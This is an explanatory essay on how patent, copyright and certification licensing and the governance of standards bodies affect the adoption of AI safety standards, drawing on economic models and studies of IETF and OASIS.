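# How the licensing and governance of technical standards shape the adoption of AI safety standards

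## What a technical standard is, who writes it and what has to be licensed

A technical standard is a document that sets out an agreed way to make, describe, test or manage something. Standards define paper sizes, USB plugs and the format of web pages. *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), follows an international guide in using a narrower, formal definition, which also requires that the document be based on consensus and approved by a recognised body. Most people who follow a standard do so by choice, though a law or a contract can leave them little choice in practice.

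An AI safety standard is an agreed document on how to test, manage, record or limit the risks of an AI system or its developer. It is more detailed than a statement of principles. Mueller and Yoo point out in *Taking Standards Seriously* (2025) that words like "fairness" and "accountability" give an engineer little idea of what to build. Governments increasingly look to standards writers for the missing detail. As a result, procedural questions (who may vote on a draft, who owns the text, what a user has to pay) now affect how AI companies handle risk.

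### Kinds of standard

Compatibility standards, such as the Model Context Protocol for connecting AI models to outside tools and data, let products work together. Each new adopter makes such a standard more useful to the others, and a company that ignores it soon has a product that does not work with theirs.

A test-method standard specifies how to measure something, so that laboratories can compare their results. ISO/IEC TS 4213 does this for machine-learning systems that sort items into classes, such as scans with and without a tumour. It doesn't set a passing score, so whoever relies on the result still has to decide what score is good enough.

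Product-safety standards set requirements for the product. An AI example is ISO/IEC TS 22440, a three-part project on AI and functional safety, the branch of engineering concerned with whether protective systems, such as emergency brakes, work when needed. Management-system standards cover an organisation's policies, responsibilities, records and internal reviews. The best-known one for AI is ISO/IEC 42001. One reason to distinguish these types is that a company can run an orderly management system and still release a model that does badly on every safety test.

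AI standards deal mostly with concepts and management. NIST counted the output of the main international AI standards committee in June 2024 and found that 3 of its 28 published projects, and 4 of the 33 in progress, dealt with measurement. NIST also observed that AI systems, unlike telephones, often work well without standard interfaces. This affects adoption because an AI developer that skips a risk-management standard still has a working product, whereas a phone that departs from the network standard cannot make calls.

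### Who writes them

The members of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are national standards bodies. The two organisations run a joint subcommittee on AI, SC 42, where each country has one vote. Companies have no vote of their own, but they can work through their national body or send experts to the working groups that draft the standards. International non-profit organisations can obtain "liaison" status, which lets them comment but not vote. The highest level of liaison status also lets them propose new projects. Hosts are not allowed to charge for attending meetings, but someone still has to pay for each expert's time and travel, which a large AI company can afford more easily than a charity can.

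CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts, and CEN brings together the national bodies of 34 countries. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, was created in 2020 and writes standards to support the EU's AI Act, including EN 18286 on quality management. NIST says outsiders sometimes find their participation there limited.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which wrote many of the internet's core protocols, has no formal membership for countries, companies or individuals. According to Mueller and Yoo, anyone may join its work, which happens on mailing lists and at three meetings a year.

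Consortia are groups of companies, usually fee-paying, that write standards outside the formal national and international system. They have multiplied since the early 1980s. *A study of IPR policies and practices* (Bekkers and Updegrove, 2012) cites a list of more than 840 standards-setting organisations of all kinds in information and communications technology, and the list was still growing.

Government agencies write some documents themselves, as NIST did with its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. More often, at least in the United States, they bring others together to write them. In February 2026 NIST launched an initiative on standards for AI agents, meaning AI systems that act on their own. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists three aims: to help industry develop agent standards and help the United States lead in international standards bodies, to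 foster open-source protocols maintained by a community of developers, and to advance research on agent security and identity.

Finally, a firm can set a standard on its own. Mueller and Yoo give the example of CUDA, Nvidia's software platform for running computations on its chips, which at one point was nearly indispensable for training advanced models. CUDA does not meet the formal definition above because no committee voted on it, but it became a de facto standard through market adoption.

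### From proposal to revision

ISO and IEC publish their procedures in full. The latest edition of the *Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026) sets out the following route for a new international standard. "Participating members" are the countries that have signed up for active work on the relevant committee.

| Stage | Default period | What it takes to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | 12-week vote | Two-thirds of participating members voting; four or five of them must also commit experts |
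| Working draft | No set period | Consensus in the working group |
| Committee draft | 8 weeks for comments | Consensus among participating members, as the chair judges it |
| Enquiry draft | 12-week vote of all national bodies | Two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Final draft | 6-week vote of all national bodies | The same double threshold |

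The comment and voting periods add up to 38 weeks, not counting time for writing. A committee can skip the committee draft, and it can skip the final vote if the enquiry draft passes and needs no technical changes. ISO and IEC cancel a project that has not reached the final-draft stage after 36 months, with one possible extension of up to a year.

"Consensus" here means the absence of sustained opposition on a substantial issue from "any important part of the concerned interests". It does not require unanimity. The committee's leaders decide who counts as an important part. They must try in good faith to resolve such an objection, but if they fail, the standard can still go ahead and the objector can appeal.

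The double threshold at the enquiry stage gives some power to countries that took no part in the drafting. Suppose 30 participating members and 10 other countries vote, and the participating members split 20 to 10 in favour, which is exactly the required two-thirds. If all 10 other countries vote yes, 10 of the 40 votes are negative, which is exactly the maximum of a quarter, and the draft passes. If one of those countries votes no instead, the draft fails. A "no" without technical comments does not count.

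The public can also comment at the enquiry stage, through the national bodies. ISO expects its members to show the draft to as wide a range of people in their countries as they can and to base their vote on the comments. When ISO/IEC 42001 was at this stage, anyone with a free account at BSI, the British national body, could read the draft and comment on it until 2 January 2023 (AI Standards Hub, 2022). Other standards bodies take comments only from members or from a group they select (AI Standards Hub).

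The test-method standard 4213 shows the pace in practice. ISO/IEC (2022) published it on 13 October 2022 as a Technical Specification, a lighter kind of document that needs a two-thirds vote of the committee but no enquiry among all countries. ISO/IEC's records show that the committee had marked it for revision by May 2024. A full international standard will replace it and cover regression (predicting a number), clustering and recommendation as well as classification. The replacement was at the pre-draft stage in July 2024 (ISO/IEC, 2024), and the enquiry draft was registered on 29 May 2026 (ISO/IEC, 2026). OpenAI released ChatGPT seven weeks after the original was published, but the replacement's title still includes no text-generating task, though SC 42 has a separate project on evaluating language systems.

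A committee can start a revision whenever it sees the need, but the revision goes back to the working-draft stage and through the later votes again. The committee must review a first edition within five years, and after that it can confirm the text for up to 12 years at a time. For smaller changes it can use an amendment, which opens only part of the text. SC 42 began a second amendment to ISO/IEC 22989, its AI vocabulary, in October 2025, three years after the standard was published. When there is an urgent market need, a committee can issue a Publicly Available Specification by simple majority. That document lapses after six years at most unless the committee converts it into another type of document.

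### Four separate permissions

Using a standard may require up to four permissions, possibly from four different owners, so someone who has a copy may still not be allowed to use it.

Patents on the technique a standard describes have caused the most expensive disputes. A patent is standard-essential if nobody can follow the standard without infringing it. As early as 1932, a committee of the American standards association recommended keeping patented designs out of standards as a general rule, with exceptions for owners who would license them without "monopolistic tendencies". Patents allowed into standards later became very valuable. Bekkers and Updegrove report that a group including Apple and Microsoft paid $4.5 billion for a large part of the patents of Nortel, a bankrupt Canadian telecoms firm, and that observers believed many of these were essential.

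Users of a standard risk hold-up, in which a patent owner demands a high royalty after they have committed to the standard and can no longer switch cheaply. Suppose a patented method saves a manufacturer €1 a unit over the best free alternative. Before the committee chooses, the owner can hardly charge more than €1 a unit. Once the manufacturer has built its products around the method and would have to spend another €9 a unit to change, the owner can charge almost €10, even though the invention is no better than before.

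Standards bodies try to prevent this by asking patent owners for promises in advance. Under a FRAND promise (also written RAND), the owner will license essential patents on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, usually for a fee. Under a royalty-free promise, everyone who implements the standard gets a licence without payment. ISO/IEC ask known patent holders for a RAND statement and normally will not publish a standard without one, but they leave the price to the parties. No set amount therefore counts as "reasonable", and Bekkers and Updegrove conclude that RAND lacks any definition. They also note that heavy obligations can discourage patent owners from joining the work or contributing their technology. When a standard's essential patents have many owners, a patent pool can license several owners' patents together. A user then signs one contract for those patents, but an owner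 outside the pool can still charge separately.

Copyright also applies to the text of a standard. ISO and IEC own the copyright in their standards and drafts, and national bodies sell copies. The German body, DIN, charges from €182 for ISO/IEC TS 4213, which is 33 pages long in English, and from €76.70 for the ISO/IEC draft of its replacement. Charging is a policy choice, since the vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 22989 is free, as are NIST's publications. A large developer can easily afford €182, but the price is more of an obstacle to a student, a journalist or a small charity wanting to check what a company means when it advertises conformity, particularly as one standard often refers the reader to several more.

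A certification mark is a trademark that others may use only if they have passed the owner's test of conformity. Buying a copy of the standard does not give the buyer the right to use the mark. It therefore matters who does the testing. For AI management systems, ISO/IEC (2024) drafted ISO/IEC 42006 so that accreditation bodies could judge the competence of the firms that issue certificates.

The last permission is the licence for any reference software or test data. NIST observes that adopters often need datasets, benchmarks and a working example of the code before they can implement a standard. Each can carry its own licence. For AI test methods, these licences may matter more than patents, because two developers who follow the same procedure on different data do not produce comparable scores. The owner of a good test set also has a legitimate reason to restrict it, because a high score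 means little once the questions have leaked into training data.

### How a standard comes into use

Market demand is the simplest route to adoption. Companies adopt a standard because it saves them work or because customers ask for it. Large customers, including governments, can also write the standard into their contracts. NIST (2019) listed buying standards-based products as one way for federal agencies to support AI standards, and the law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised financial institutions to take part early in NIST's work on AI agents, before the results became part of procurement requirements and supervision. Insurers can similarly make conformity a condition of cover or charge conforming companies less.

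EU law mostly rewards companies for following technical standards rather than compelling them to. The European Commission requests a harmonised standard to support a law. Once the Commission has cited the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities presume its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A company may prove compliance some other way, but it then has to make the case itself.

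Institutions that write standards can be compared on three tests. The first is breadth of adoption, meaning how many of the companies whose risks a standard addresses follow it, and whether they include the ones that matter most. The evidence on this is usually poor. NIST reports that most standards bodies do not track what happens to their documents after publication, and calls sales, downloads and national adoptions loose proxies for use. For example, SIST (2026), Slovenia's standards body, republished ISO/IEC 42001 as a national standard in May, but that by itself changed nothing inside any company. Even when companies do follow a standard, that does not prove that anyone is safer. Lane (2026), in *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, found very little research on whether standards of any kind achieve their goals, and warned that companies that adopt a standard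 may already have differed from those that do not.

Resistance to capture means that no group of participants can shape a standard, or the rules for writing it, to serve their own interests at the expense of the people it should protect. Voting rights, who pays for the participating experts, and what happened to the objections those experts heard all give a first indication of it.

Speed of revision is how long a body takes to publish a correction once a gap is known. Faster is not always better, because NIST warns that a standard written ahead of the science may be useless or harmful, but a late one may come after the technology is gone or the incumbents are entrenched. Speed can also make a body do worse on the other two tests. ISO and IEC let a committee save months by issuing a Technical Specification, which skips the stage where countries outside the committee, and the public through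 their national bodies, can object.

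## What economic models predict about adopting a standard

Whether a company adopts a voluntary standard depends on what adoption costs, what the company gains from it and, often, what other companies do. Economists have modelled this choice since the 1980s, mostly for compatibility standards. Their results apply only partly to AI safety standards, because much of the benefit of a safety standard goes to people outside the company that pays to adopt it.

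### Network effects

A product has network effects when each user benefits from other people using it. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, described several kinds. With telephones the effect is direct, since a new subscriber is one more person to call. With personal computers it is indirect, because programmers write more software for a machine that more people buy. The availability of repairs can also depend on how many people own a product. Buyers were wary of foreign cars at first because few garages knew how to service them.

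In Katz and Shapiro's model, buyers guess how large each firm's network will be, and firms then decide how much to sell. The model keeps only the outcomes in which the guesses turn out to be right. The price that firm *i* can charge is

pᵢ = A + v(yᵢ) − z

where A is the most that any buyer would pay for the product without a network, v(yᵢ) is the value of a network of the size buyers expect firm *i* to have, and z is the total quantity that all firms sell. Suppose two firms make equally good but incompatible products, and buyers value the network they expect from firm 1 at 4 and the one they expect from firm 2 at 1. Firm 1 can then charge 3 more, which leads it to sell more. If network effects are strong enough, the buyers' guess comes true for no better reason than that they made it.

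When all products are compatible, every user belongs to the same network. The model then has only one outcome, and total sales are higher than with partial or no compatibility. Firms may still refuse to make their products compatible. A firm with a large network or a strong reputation tends to oppose a common standard because compatibility would let rivals share its advantage, while small firms tend to want one.

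An industry standard needs the agreement of the firms that will use it, so a large firm can block it. Suppose a standard costs each of two firms 1 to implement and, before that cost, lowers the larger firm's profit by 1 and raises the smaller firm's by 5. Together they would gain 2, but the larger firm would lose 2 and so would refuse. The smaller firm could secure its consent with any payment between 2 and 4. Katz and Shapiro mention licence fees as one possible form of payment, so a royalty can sometimes lead firms to adopt a standard that the larger firm would otherwise block.

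Even firms that can pay each other may reject a standard that would benefit society, because they don't count consumers' gains. If compatibility costs an industry 10, raises its profits by 8 before that cost, and is worth 5 to consumers, the firms will reject it and society will lose a net gain of 3. When a standard covers only part of an industry, firms can also adopt it too readily. The members may profit partly by taking sales from firms outside the group, and they have no reason to count those firms' losses. Consortia that include only some of the companies in a market therefore warrant some caution.

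Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner showed in a 1985 paper that firms will all switch from an old standard to a new one if they all prefer the new one and know that the others do, because each can see that its own move will lead the next firm to follow. If they are unsure of one another's preferences, they may show what economists call excess inertia, in which they all wait even though they would all be better off on the new standard.

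*Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) considers how timing can make adoption harder when firms have to switch gradually. The first firms to move suffer most from the temporary incompatibility, so nobody wants to go first. The opposite error, switching too readily (excess momentum), is also possible, because those who switch ignore the harm to those left on the old standard. Announcing a product early can decide which standard wins, and a temporary price cut can keep a rival out permanently.

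Critics of the theory dispute how often markets get stuck like this, and argue that firms find ways to coordinate when the gains are large enough. *Governing the Anti-commons* (Simcoe, 2013) cites a 1994 argument that users may get most of the available benefit even where network effects are everywhere.

### Two adoption games

Suppose two firms decide separately whether to adopt a compatibility standard. A firm that adopts alone loses 2, because it has rebuilt its product and the other firm's product still doesn't work with it. If both adopt, each gains 3. A firm that doesn't adopt gets 0.

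If a firm thinks the other firm will adopt with probability p, its expected gain from adopting is 3p − 2(1 − p) = 5p − 2, which is positive when p is above 0.4. The outcome is stable if both firms adopt or if neither does.

If each adopter pays a royalty of 1, its gain falls from 3 to 2 and its loss rises from 2 to 3. The expected gain is now 5p − 3, so the threshold rises to 0.6. The firms would still do better by adopting together, but each has to be more confident that the other will adopt before it does so itself.

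The threshold also depends on when the owner collects the royalty. If the owner waives it for a firm that adopts alone, the payoffs are +2 and −2 and the threshold is 0.5. In the royalty-free version, a sponsor or a government could promise slightly more than 2 to any firm that adopts alone. Adopting would then be the better choice whatever the other firm did, so both would adopt and the sponsor would never have to pay.

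Now suppose a safety standard costs each adopter 4. An accident would hurt the whole industry's reputation, and each firm that adopts the standard makes an accident less likely. Each adoption is therefore worth 3 to each of the two firms, even if only one of them adopts.

| A firm's payoff | The other firm adopts | The other firm does not |
|---|---|---|
| Compatibility standard: adopt | +3 | −2 |
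| Compatibility standard: don't adopt | 0 | 0 |
| Safety standard: adopt | +2 | −1 |
| Safety standard: don't adopt | +3 | 0 |

Adopting the safety standard costs a firm 4 and returns only 3 to it, so adopting always leaves the firm worse off by 1. Neither firm adopts, although each would have gained 2 if both had. Confidence in the other firm doesn't help, because even a firm that is certain its rival will adopt does better by not adopting.

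A penalty for refusing does help, and both firms adopt if it is more than 1. The penalty could be a fine, a lost contract or a higher insurance premium, and a reward of the same size for adopting would work equally well. A royalty of 1 on the standard raises the cost of adopting to 5, so the penalty has to be more than 2. In the compatibility game, enough confidence can overcome a royalty of that size, but the safety game requires a larger penalty or a smaller royalty.

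The penalty must also be larger if more firms share the same benefit. If each adopter still creates a total benefit of 6 but six firms share it equally, an adopter gets back only 1 of the 4 it spends, so the penalty for refusing must exceed 3.

A penalty for lacking a certificate may lead firms to get certified without changing much else. Suppose that full adoption leaves a firm 1 worse off, refusal leaves it 2 worse off because of the penalty, and the firm can get the certificate for 0.5 by writing the required documents and changing nothing else. The firm will choose the paperwork. If an inspection catches paper adopters with probability q, and those caught also pay the penalty of 2, then paper adoption costs 0.5 + 2q on average, and full adoption is cheaper only when q is above a quarter. When paperwork alone can earn the certificate, the quality of the inspections matters as much as the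 size of the penalty.

Licence terms can provide part of the reward for adopting a standard. Simcoe describes certification as an extra incentive to comply when network effects are weak. For example, the consortium behind HDMI, the standard for connecting televisions, charged manufacturers $0.15 a unit, but only $0.05 if they put its logo on their products and promotional material.

AI safety standards include both kinds. A common way for AI agents to identify themselves is close to the compatibility game, because an identity that no other system recognises is of little use. A shared format for incident reports is also close to that game. So are security rules written into a protocol that developers need anyway, such as the Model Context Protocol, because a developer who wants to connect to other people's tools will adopt the rules along with the rest of the protocol.

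Standards that require long testing before release, costly protection against theft of a model, or limits on what a model may do are closer to the safety game. A developer that follows them spends more money and releases later, while its rivals share the benefit of fewer accidents and may win customers in the meantime. The public also benefits, but neither firm's payoffs include that benefit.

Several of the best-known standards fall in between. ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard, costs money to follow, but a company may recover the cost if its customers ask for certificates. A test-method standard such as ISO/IEC TS 4213 becomes more useful as more developers publish comparable results, though a developer that expects a bad score would rather not publish them. NIST observed that AI systems often work well without standard interfaces, so most of the demanding safety standards probably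 belong to the safety game. If so, getting developers to agree is not enough, and someone must also put those who refuse at a disadvantage.

### Several owners charging for one standard

When several owners each hold a patent that users of a standard need, they tend to charge more in total than a single owner would, an effect called royalty stacking. Simcoe traces the idea to the economist Augustin Cournot, who showed in 1838 that separate monopolists selling complementary goods produce less than a single monopolist would.

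Suppose the total royalty per unit is P, there are no other costs, and demand is 1 − P, so nobody buys at a royalty of 1. If one owner charges r and the others together charge R, that owner earns r(1 − R − r), which is highest when 1 − R − 2r = 0.

With three identical owners, R equals 2r, so 1 − 4r = 0 and each charges 0.25. The total is 0.75 and the quantity sold is 0.25. With n owners the total is n/(n + 1), so as n grows it approaches 1, the price at which nobody buys.

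If the three owners form a patent pool, they choose a single P to maximise P(1 − P). The answer is 0.5.

| | Total royalty | Quantity sold | Owners' total income | Users' gain after paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate owners | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| A pool of all three | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Royalty-free | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

The pool charges less than the three owners would charge in total if they set their royalties separately, and it earns more. This is because an owner acting alone keeps all the extra revenue from raising its royalty, while the resulting drop in sales reduces income for all three.

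But each owner has a reason to stay out of the pool. If one does, the pool and the outsider each charge a third, as two separate owners would, for a total of 0.67. The outsider earns 0.111, compared with 0.083 as a member. The two owners in the pool earn 0.056 each, less than the 0.0625 they would earn with no pool at all. This incentive helps explain why real patent pools often cover only some of a standard's patents.

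Royalty-free terms rank best in the calculation, both for users and overall, partly because it assumes the inventions already exist. An owner that expects no royalties may keep its technology out of the standard, as Bekkers and Updegrove noted, or may never develop it.

The argument also applies beyond patents. A developer that needs the text of a standard, a restricted test set and a certification mark from three different owners faces three separate charges for things that are useful only together. Unlike royalties, flat fees don't raise the cost of each extra unit, but they can keep small companies and outside researchers away altogether. Rules on licensing matter most when a law leaves companies little choice about following a safety standard, because owners then lose few sales by charging more.

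### Why committees are slow

Firms can settle on a standard through a committee instead of a contest in the market. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) lists committees alongside uncoordinated adoption, following a leading firm, and using converters or several systems at once. In the compatibility game, the hard part is getting the committee to reach a decision. Once made, the decision can be enough by itself to bring about adoption, because it gives each firm a reason to expect that the others will adopt.

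Simcoe (2010), in *Standard Setting Committees*, modelled a committee in which every member has its own proposal. In each round, the members pay the cost of taking part, and each may find an improvement to its design. The member with the best design then offers it to the others and may add concessions. The standard passes only if everyone accepts, which is a stricter rule than ISO's version of consensus.

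In this model, some delay is worthwhile because the designs improve. The talks run too long only when two conditions both hold: members gain privately from having their own design chosen, and concessions are an inefficient way to compensate the losers. Suppose a loser needs a concession worth 2 to accept, but half the value of any concession is lost, perhaps because a technical compromise makes the design clumsier, so the winner would have to give up 4. If agreement now is worth only 3 to the winner, it won't make the offer and the talks continue, although a cash payment of 2 would have left both sides better off. Standards bodies discourage cash payments, partly for fear of competition law. Simcoe tested the model on the IETF's records and found that work was slower where private-sector participation was higher.

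*Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2009) models the harder case, in which no concessions are possible. Two sponsors each know the quality of their own proposal but not the other's. They hold out until one gives in, which game theorists call a war of attrition. If the chosen proposal has quality q, its sponsor gets Wq and the loser gets Lq, with W larger than L. A sponsor with a better proposal has more to gain from winning, so it waits longer, and the better proposal wins.

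The price is delay. Farrell and Simcoe measure vested interest as v = (W − L)/L and find that a sponsor with quality q gives in after

t(q) = (v/r) × log(μ/K(q))

where r is the rate at which the sponsors discount the future, μ is the average quality of proposals, and K(q) is the part of that average which comes from proposals better than q. The waiting time is proportional to v.

Licensing terms directly affect vested interest, v. Suppose a standard is worth 2 to each side per unit of quality, and the winner charges the loser a royalty of 1. The winner's payoff, W, is then 3, the loser's payoff, L, is 1, and v is 2. If the royalty falls to 0.5, W is 2.5, L is 1.5 and v is two-thirds, so every sponsor waits only a third as long. Under royalty-free terms, v is 0 and sponsors have no reason to hold out, provided only royalties are at stake. Farrell and Simcoe expect FRAND promises to reduce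 v too, but less reliably, because nobody has defined a reasonable price. They also find that reducing vested interest can strengthen the incentive to improve a proposal, because the winner collects its reward sooner. Holding meetings more often is unlikely to help much when the obstacle is bargaining.

Another remedy is a neutral tie-breaker, who doesn't need to know which proposal is better. Weak proposals drop out early, so waiting is informative at first. Later on, both remaining proposals are probably good, so choosing the better one matters less, while delay is as harmful as before. For many common distributions of quality, the best plan is to let the dispute continue for a while and then choose at random.

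In the model, sponsors with poor proposals concede before the coin toss. If a rival has held out that long, such a sponsor concludes that the rival's proposal is probably much better and would prefer that the rival win.

In practice the tie-breaker could be an independent member with a deciding vote, a very large customer, or a government that will make its own choice if the industry hasn't agreed by a certain date. A deadline that only ends the project is weaker, because the sides can start again. The ISO/IEC rule that cancels late projects after 36 months looks like this weaker kind.

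A committee can also start early, before companies have products to defend. Farrell and Simcoe compare this to choosing at random, since there is less evidence about which design is better. The internet's original addressing system, for example, was chosen early and had room for about four billion addresses, which proved too few. AI safety committees face the same trade-off, and their methods may be out of date in a year or two.

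The war-of-attrition model assumes that both sponsors prefer either proposal to no standard and earn nothing until they agree. These assumptions are plausible for a plug or a modem, but they can fail for a safety standard. A company that would have to slow its releases under every proposed version gains from each month of delay, so its willingness to hold out is not evidence of its proposal's quality. A weak safety standard may also be worse than none, because it can lead customers and regulators to trust a system they should have questioned.

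These two failures make a random tie-breaker less attractive for safety standards. Farrell and Simcoe warn that sponsors might submit poor proposals if they knew a coin toss would decide the outcome, and a company that prefers lax rules has more reason than most to do so. A tie-breaker for an AI safety standard would probably need enough expertise to reject proposals below some minimum.

If small firms are keener to have a standard, as Katz and Shapiro argue, large companies may have an advantage because they can wait longer for the version they want. Farrell and Simcoe measure a committee's performance by what its participants gain. They acknowledge that people outside the committee may have different interests, such as wanting a quick decision when they bear none of the burden of faster work. With AI safety, these people include anyone a faulty system might harm.

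### Choosing a friendly standards body

So far the standards body has been fixed, but a company promoting a technology can often choose among several. Lerner and Tirole (2006) modeled this choice in *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*. The company, or sponsor, first selects a body, which examines the technology and decides whether to endorse it. Users then decide whether to adopt it. A strict body is more likely to reject the technology, but its approval is more convincing to users.

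*The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations* (Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, 2006) gives a simple model in which users gain a + b + c from adopting a standard. Here a is the strength of the technology visible to everyone, b is hidden quality that only the standards body can discover, and c is the value of the sponsor's concessions, such as a lower royalty. Users adopt if they expect the sum to be at least zero.

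Suppose b is equally likely to be anything from −3 to +3, so its average is 0. Users will then adopt a technology with a = 0 even if the body endorses everything.

A technology with a = −2 needs an endorsement that raises the expected value of b to 2. The sponsor must therefore choose a body that approves only when b is above 1, which gives it a one-in-three chance of passing. If the sponsor gives users a concession worth 1, the endorsement need only raise the expected value of b to 1. The sponsor can then choose a body that approves whenever b is above −1, which doubles its chance of passing to two in three. If success is worth 3 to the sponsor without the concession and 2 with it, the concession raises expected profit from 1 to 1.33.

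In the general model, sponsors of weaker technologies both go to more credible bodies and make more concessions, while sponsors of strong technologies choose friendlier bodies and concede less. Chiao and colleagues add that this pattern should weaken when there are few bodies to choose from. A sponsor-friendly body may then demand large concessions to make weak technologies acceptable to users, and a user-friendly body may ask for few concessions to attract strong technologies. The results of their survey of nearly 60 standards bodies were largely consistent with these predictions.

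Applied to AI, the model suggests that a developer whose products customers already want has little reason to submit to a strict standards body, even if its safety practices are no better than a smaller rival's. Customers buy the product for what it can do, so the developer can choose a lenient standard without losing many of them.

The model also requires that the standards body can discover b. Measuring how safe an advanced AI system is is still difficult, and approval from a body that cannot do it adds no information. In the example, the expected value of b would stay at 0. Customers who understood this would ignore the endorsement of the weaker technology, while customers who trusted the endorsement would adopt the technology and be 2 worse off on average.

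Lerner and Tirole conclude that regulation cannot improve on the sponsor's choice when a standard is mildly attractive, and that partial regulation makes matters worse when the standard is attractive. Their analysis weighs the interests of sponsors against those of users. It leaves out the case for regulation that arises when a developer and its customers are both content with a lenient safety standard but the accidents harm other people.

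## Statistical studies of standards bodies and their rules

Economists have tested some of these predictions using the records of standards bodies. They often study the same few organisations, mainly because few others publish enough of their drafts and discussions for this kind of research.

### Commercial conflict and delay at the IETF

The IETF keeps public archives of its drafts and mailing lists. Its first meeting, in 1986, drew 21 people, and by 2001 its meetings regularly drew more than 2,000, according to *Delay and de jure standardization* (Simcoe 2006). During the 1990s companies became more involved and standards began to take longer. In his 2012 paper modelling committee bargaining, Simcoe also examined how much of the slowdown came from companies fighting over whose technology would become the standard.

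The IETF's committees, called working groups, received 3,521 drafts between 1993 and 2003. Simcoe studied the 2,601 that went through at least one revision. Drafts that became standards took an average of 774 days from first submission to final revision. The average rose from 490 days for drafts submitted in 1993 to 1,002 days for those submitted in 2001.

Simcoe measured commercial conflict with a "suit-to-beard ratio", the percentage of email domains on a working group's mailing list that belonged to .com or .net organisations in the year before a draft arrived. Simcoe reasoned that companies join as a technology nears the market, and by then they have products to protect. Across the IETF, the private sector's share of participants rose from about 50% in 1993 to over 80% by 2001.

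A working group with many company participants might also be slow because its technology is complicated or its chair is overworked. To separate these causes from commercial conflict, Simcoe compared standards with the experimental ideas and implementation guides that the IETF also publishes. These documents go through the same review as standards, often in the same working group, but the IETF doesn't endorse them and nobody has to comply with them, so companies have little reason to fight over them. If complexity or an overworked chair caused the delays, both kinds of document should take longer in the more commercial groups, but only the standards did.

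The main estimate compares 773 standards with 393 of these other documents. Each extra percentage point of commercial participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, relative to the other documents. Commercial participation grew by about 30 points over the period, which adds up to a delay of about 234 days, or nearly eight months.

The time a standard took grew by about 49 days a year, or 490 days over ten years, so commercial conflict would explain a little under half of the slowdown. Documents that nobody had much reason to fight over also slowed, by 31 days a year, so the IETF evidently had other problems. Workload was probably one of them, since Simcoe's sample contains 58 drafts from 1993 and 379 from 2001.

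The estimate depends on how the comparison is made, though all the versions below are statistically significant.

| Comparison | Extra days per percentage point | Extra days for a 30-point rise |
|---|---|---|
| Standards against other documents | 7.8 | 234 |
| The same, using only closely similar documents | 6.8 | 204 |
| The same, within individual working groups | 5.4 | 162 |
| Standards against other documents, allowing for changes of track | 12.3 | 369 |
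| Standards alone | 4.2 | 126 |

The "changes of track" row deals with the study's main weakness. The records don't show whether a draft was meant to be a standard until near the end of its review, and by then its authors may have avoided a dispute by settling for a document with no official endorsement. One proposal went through 48 revisions as a standard before the IETF published it as informational. Such cases put some contested drafts in the comparison group, which makes the main estimate too low. Simcoe therefore inferred the authors' original intention from their first draft, by counting words such as "must" and "required" that have a formal meaning in IETF standards. The resulting estimate is higher but much less precise.

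Drafts with an academic or non-profit author faced a further delay of about five months. Simcoe suggests that these authors have less to trade, since a university researcher who works on one standard cannot give way in one committee in return for support in another, as a large company can. This result is weaker than the main one and is not statistically significant when drafts are compared only within the same working group.

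Patents seemed to matter less than the presence of companies. A large increase in the patents held by the authors' employers added only about 20 days, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. Simcoe warns that this measure is noisy because it doesn't identify the few patents that a particular standard needs.

These findings don't prove that the delays were harmful. In earlier versions of the paper, Simcoe found that standards that took longer were cited more often afterwards. The arguments may have improved the standards, or important standards may attract both more arguments and more citations.

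One advantage of studying the IETF is that it had very few competitors in internet standards, so a company that disliked its chances there could not easily take its proposal elsewhere. Studies that compare several standards bodies lack this advantage.

### Comparing licensing rules across bodies

Chiao and colleagues surveyed standards bodies and found that those friendlier to technology owners asked the owners for fewer concessions and tended to have better standards.

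The survey compares bodies whose members chose to be there, and strong technologies may have gone to lenient bodies in the first place, as the forum-shopping model predicts. The survey therefore can't show whether being lenient with patent owners improves a standard, or what would happen if a given body changed its rules.

Standards bodies that required royalty-free licensing also tended to have weaker requirements to disclose patents. A likely explanation is that a patent matters less to users when its owner can't charge for it. Harvard Business School and the US National Science Foundation funded Chiao and colleagues, and neither had an obvious stake in the findings.

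Other comparisons do not examine whether the rules work. The US National Academies asked Bekkers and Updegrove to consider measures of success such as wide or quick adoption. They then agreed with the Academies to concentrate on the policies instead, and they state in their report on twelve bodies that it does not assess effectiveness or impact.

Comparing one standards body before and after a rule change removes some of the differences between bodies, but whatever prompted the change can also affect the results. Joanna Tsai and Joshua Wright studied changes at 11 standards bodies. According to a summary by the consultancy CRA, the policies appeared to respond to changes in the perceived risk of patent hold-up. If a body tightens its rules because it expects problems, a simple before-and-after comparison may make the rules appear to have caused those problems.

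### Who joined and who stayed at OASIS

OASIS, a consortium that writes standards for exchanging data, changed its patent policy in April 2005. Stoll (2014), in *Are You Still in?*, used membership records to study who joined and how long they stayed. After the change, significantly fewer organisations joined. Non-profit research organisations and systems integrators, which assemble other companies' products into working systems, made up a larger share of new members. Producers of physical goods stayed longer than before.

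Free licences may attract organisations that use standards and put off those that hope to earn royalties from them, which would explain this pattern. However, Stoll reports a correlation at a single consortium, so other changes affecting OASIS around 2005 could explain part of it.

It is also unclear how strict the new policy was. Stoll describes a switch from FRAND to royalty-free licensing, but according to OASIS's *Intellectual Property Rights (IPR) Policy FAQ*, each committee picks one of four arrangements in its charter, one of which still allows royalties. If the 2005 policy offered a similar choice, the fall in new members followed a change in the licensing options rather than a ban on royalties.

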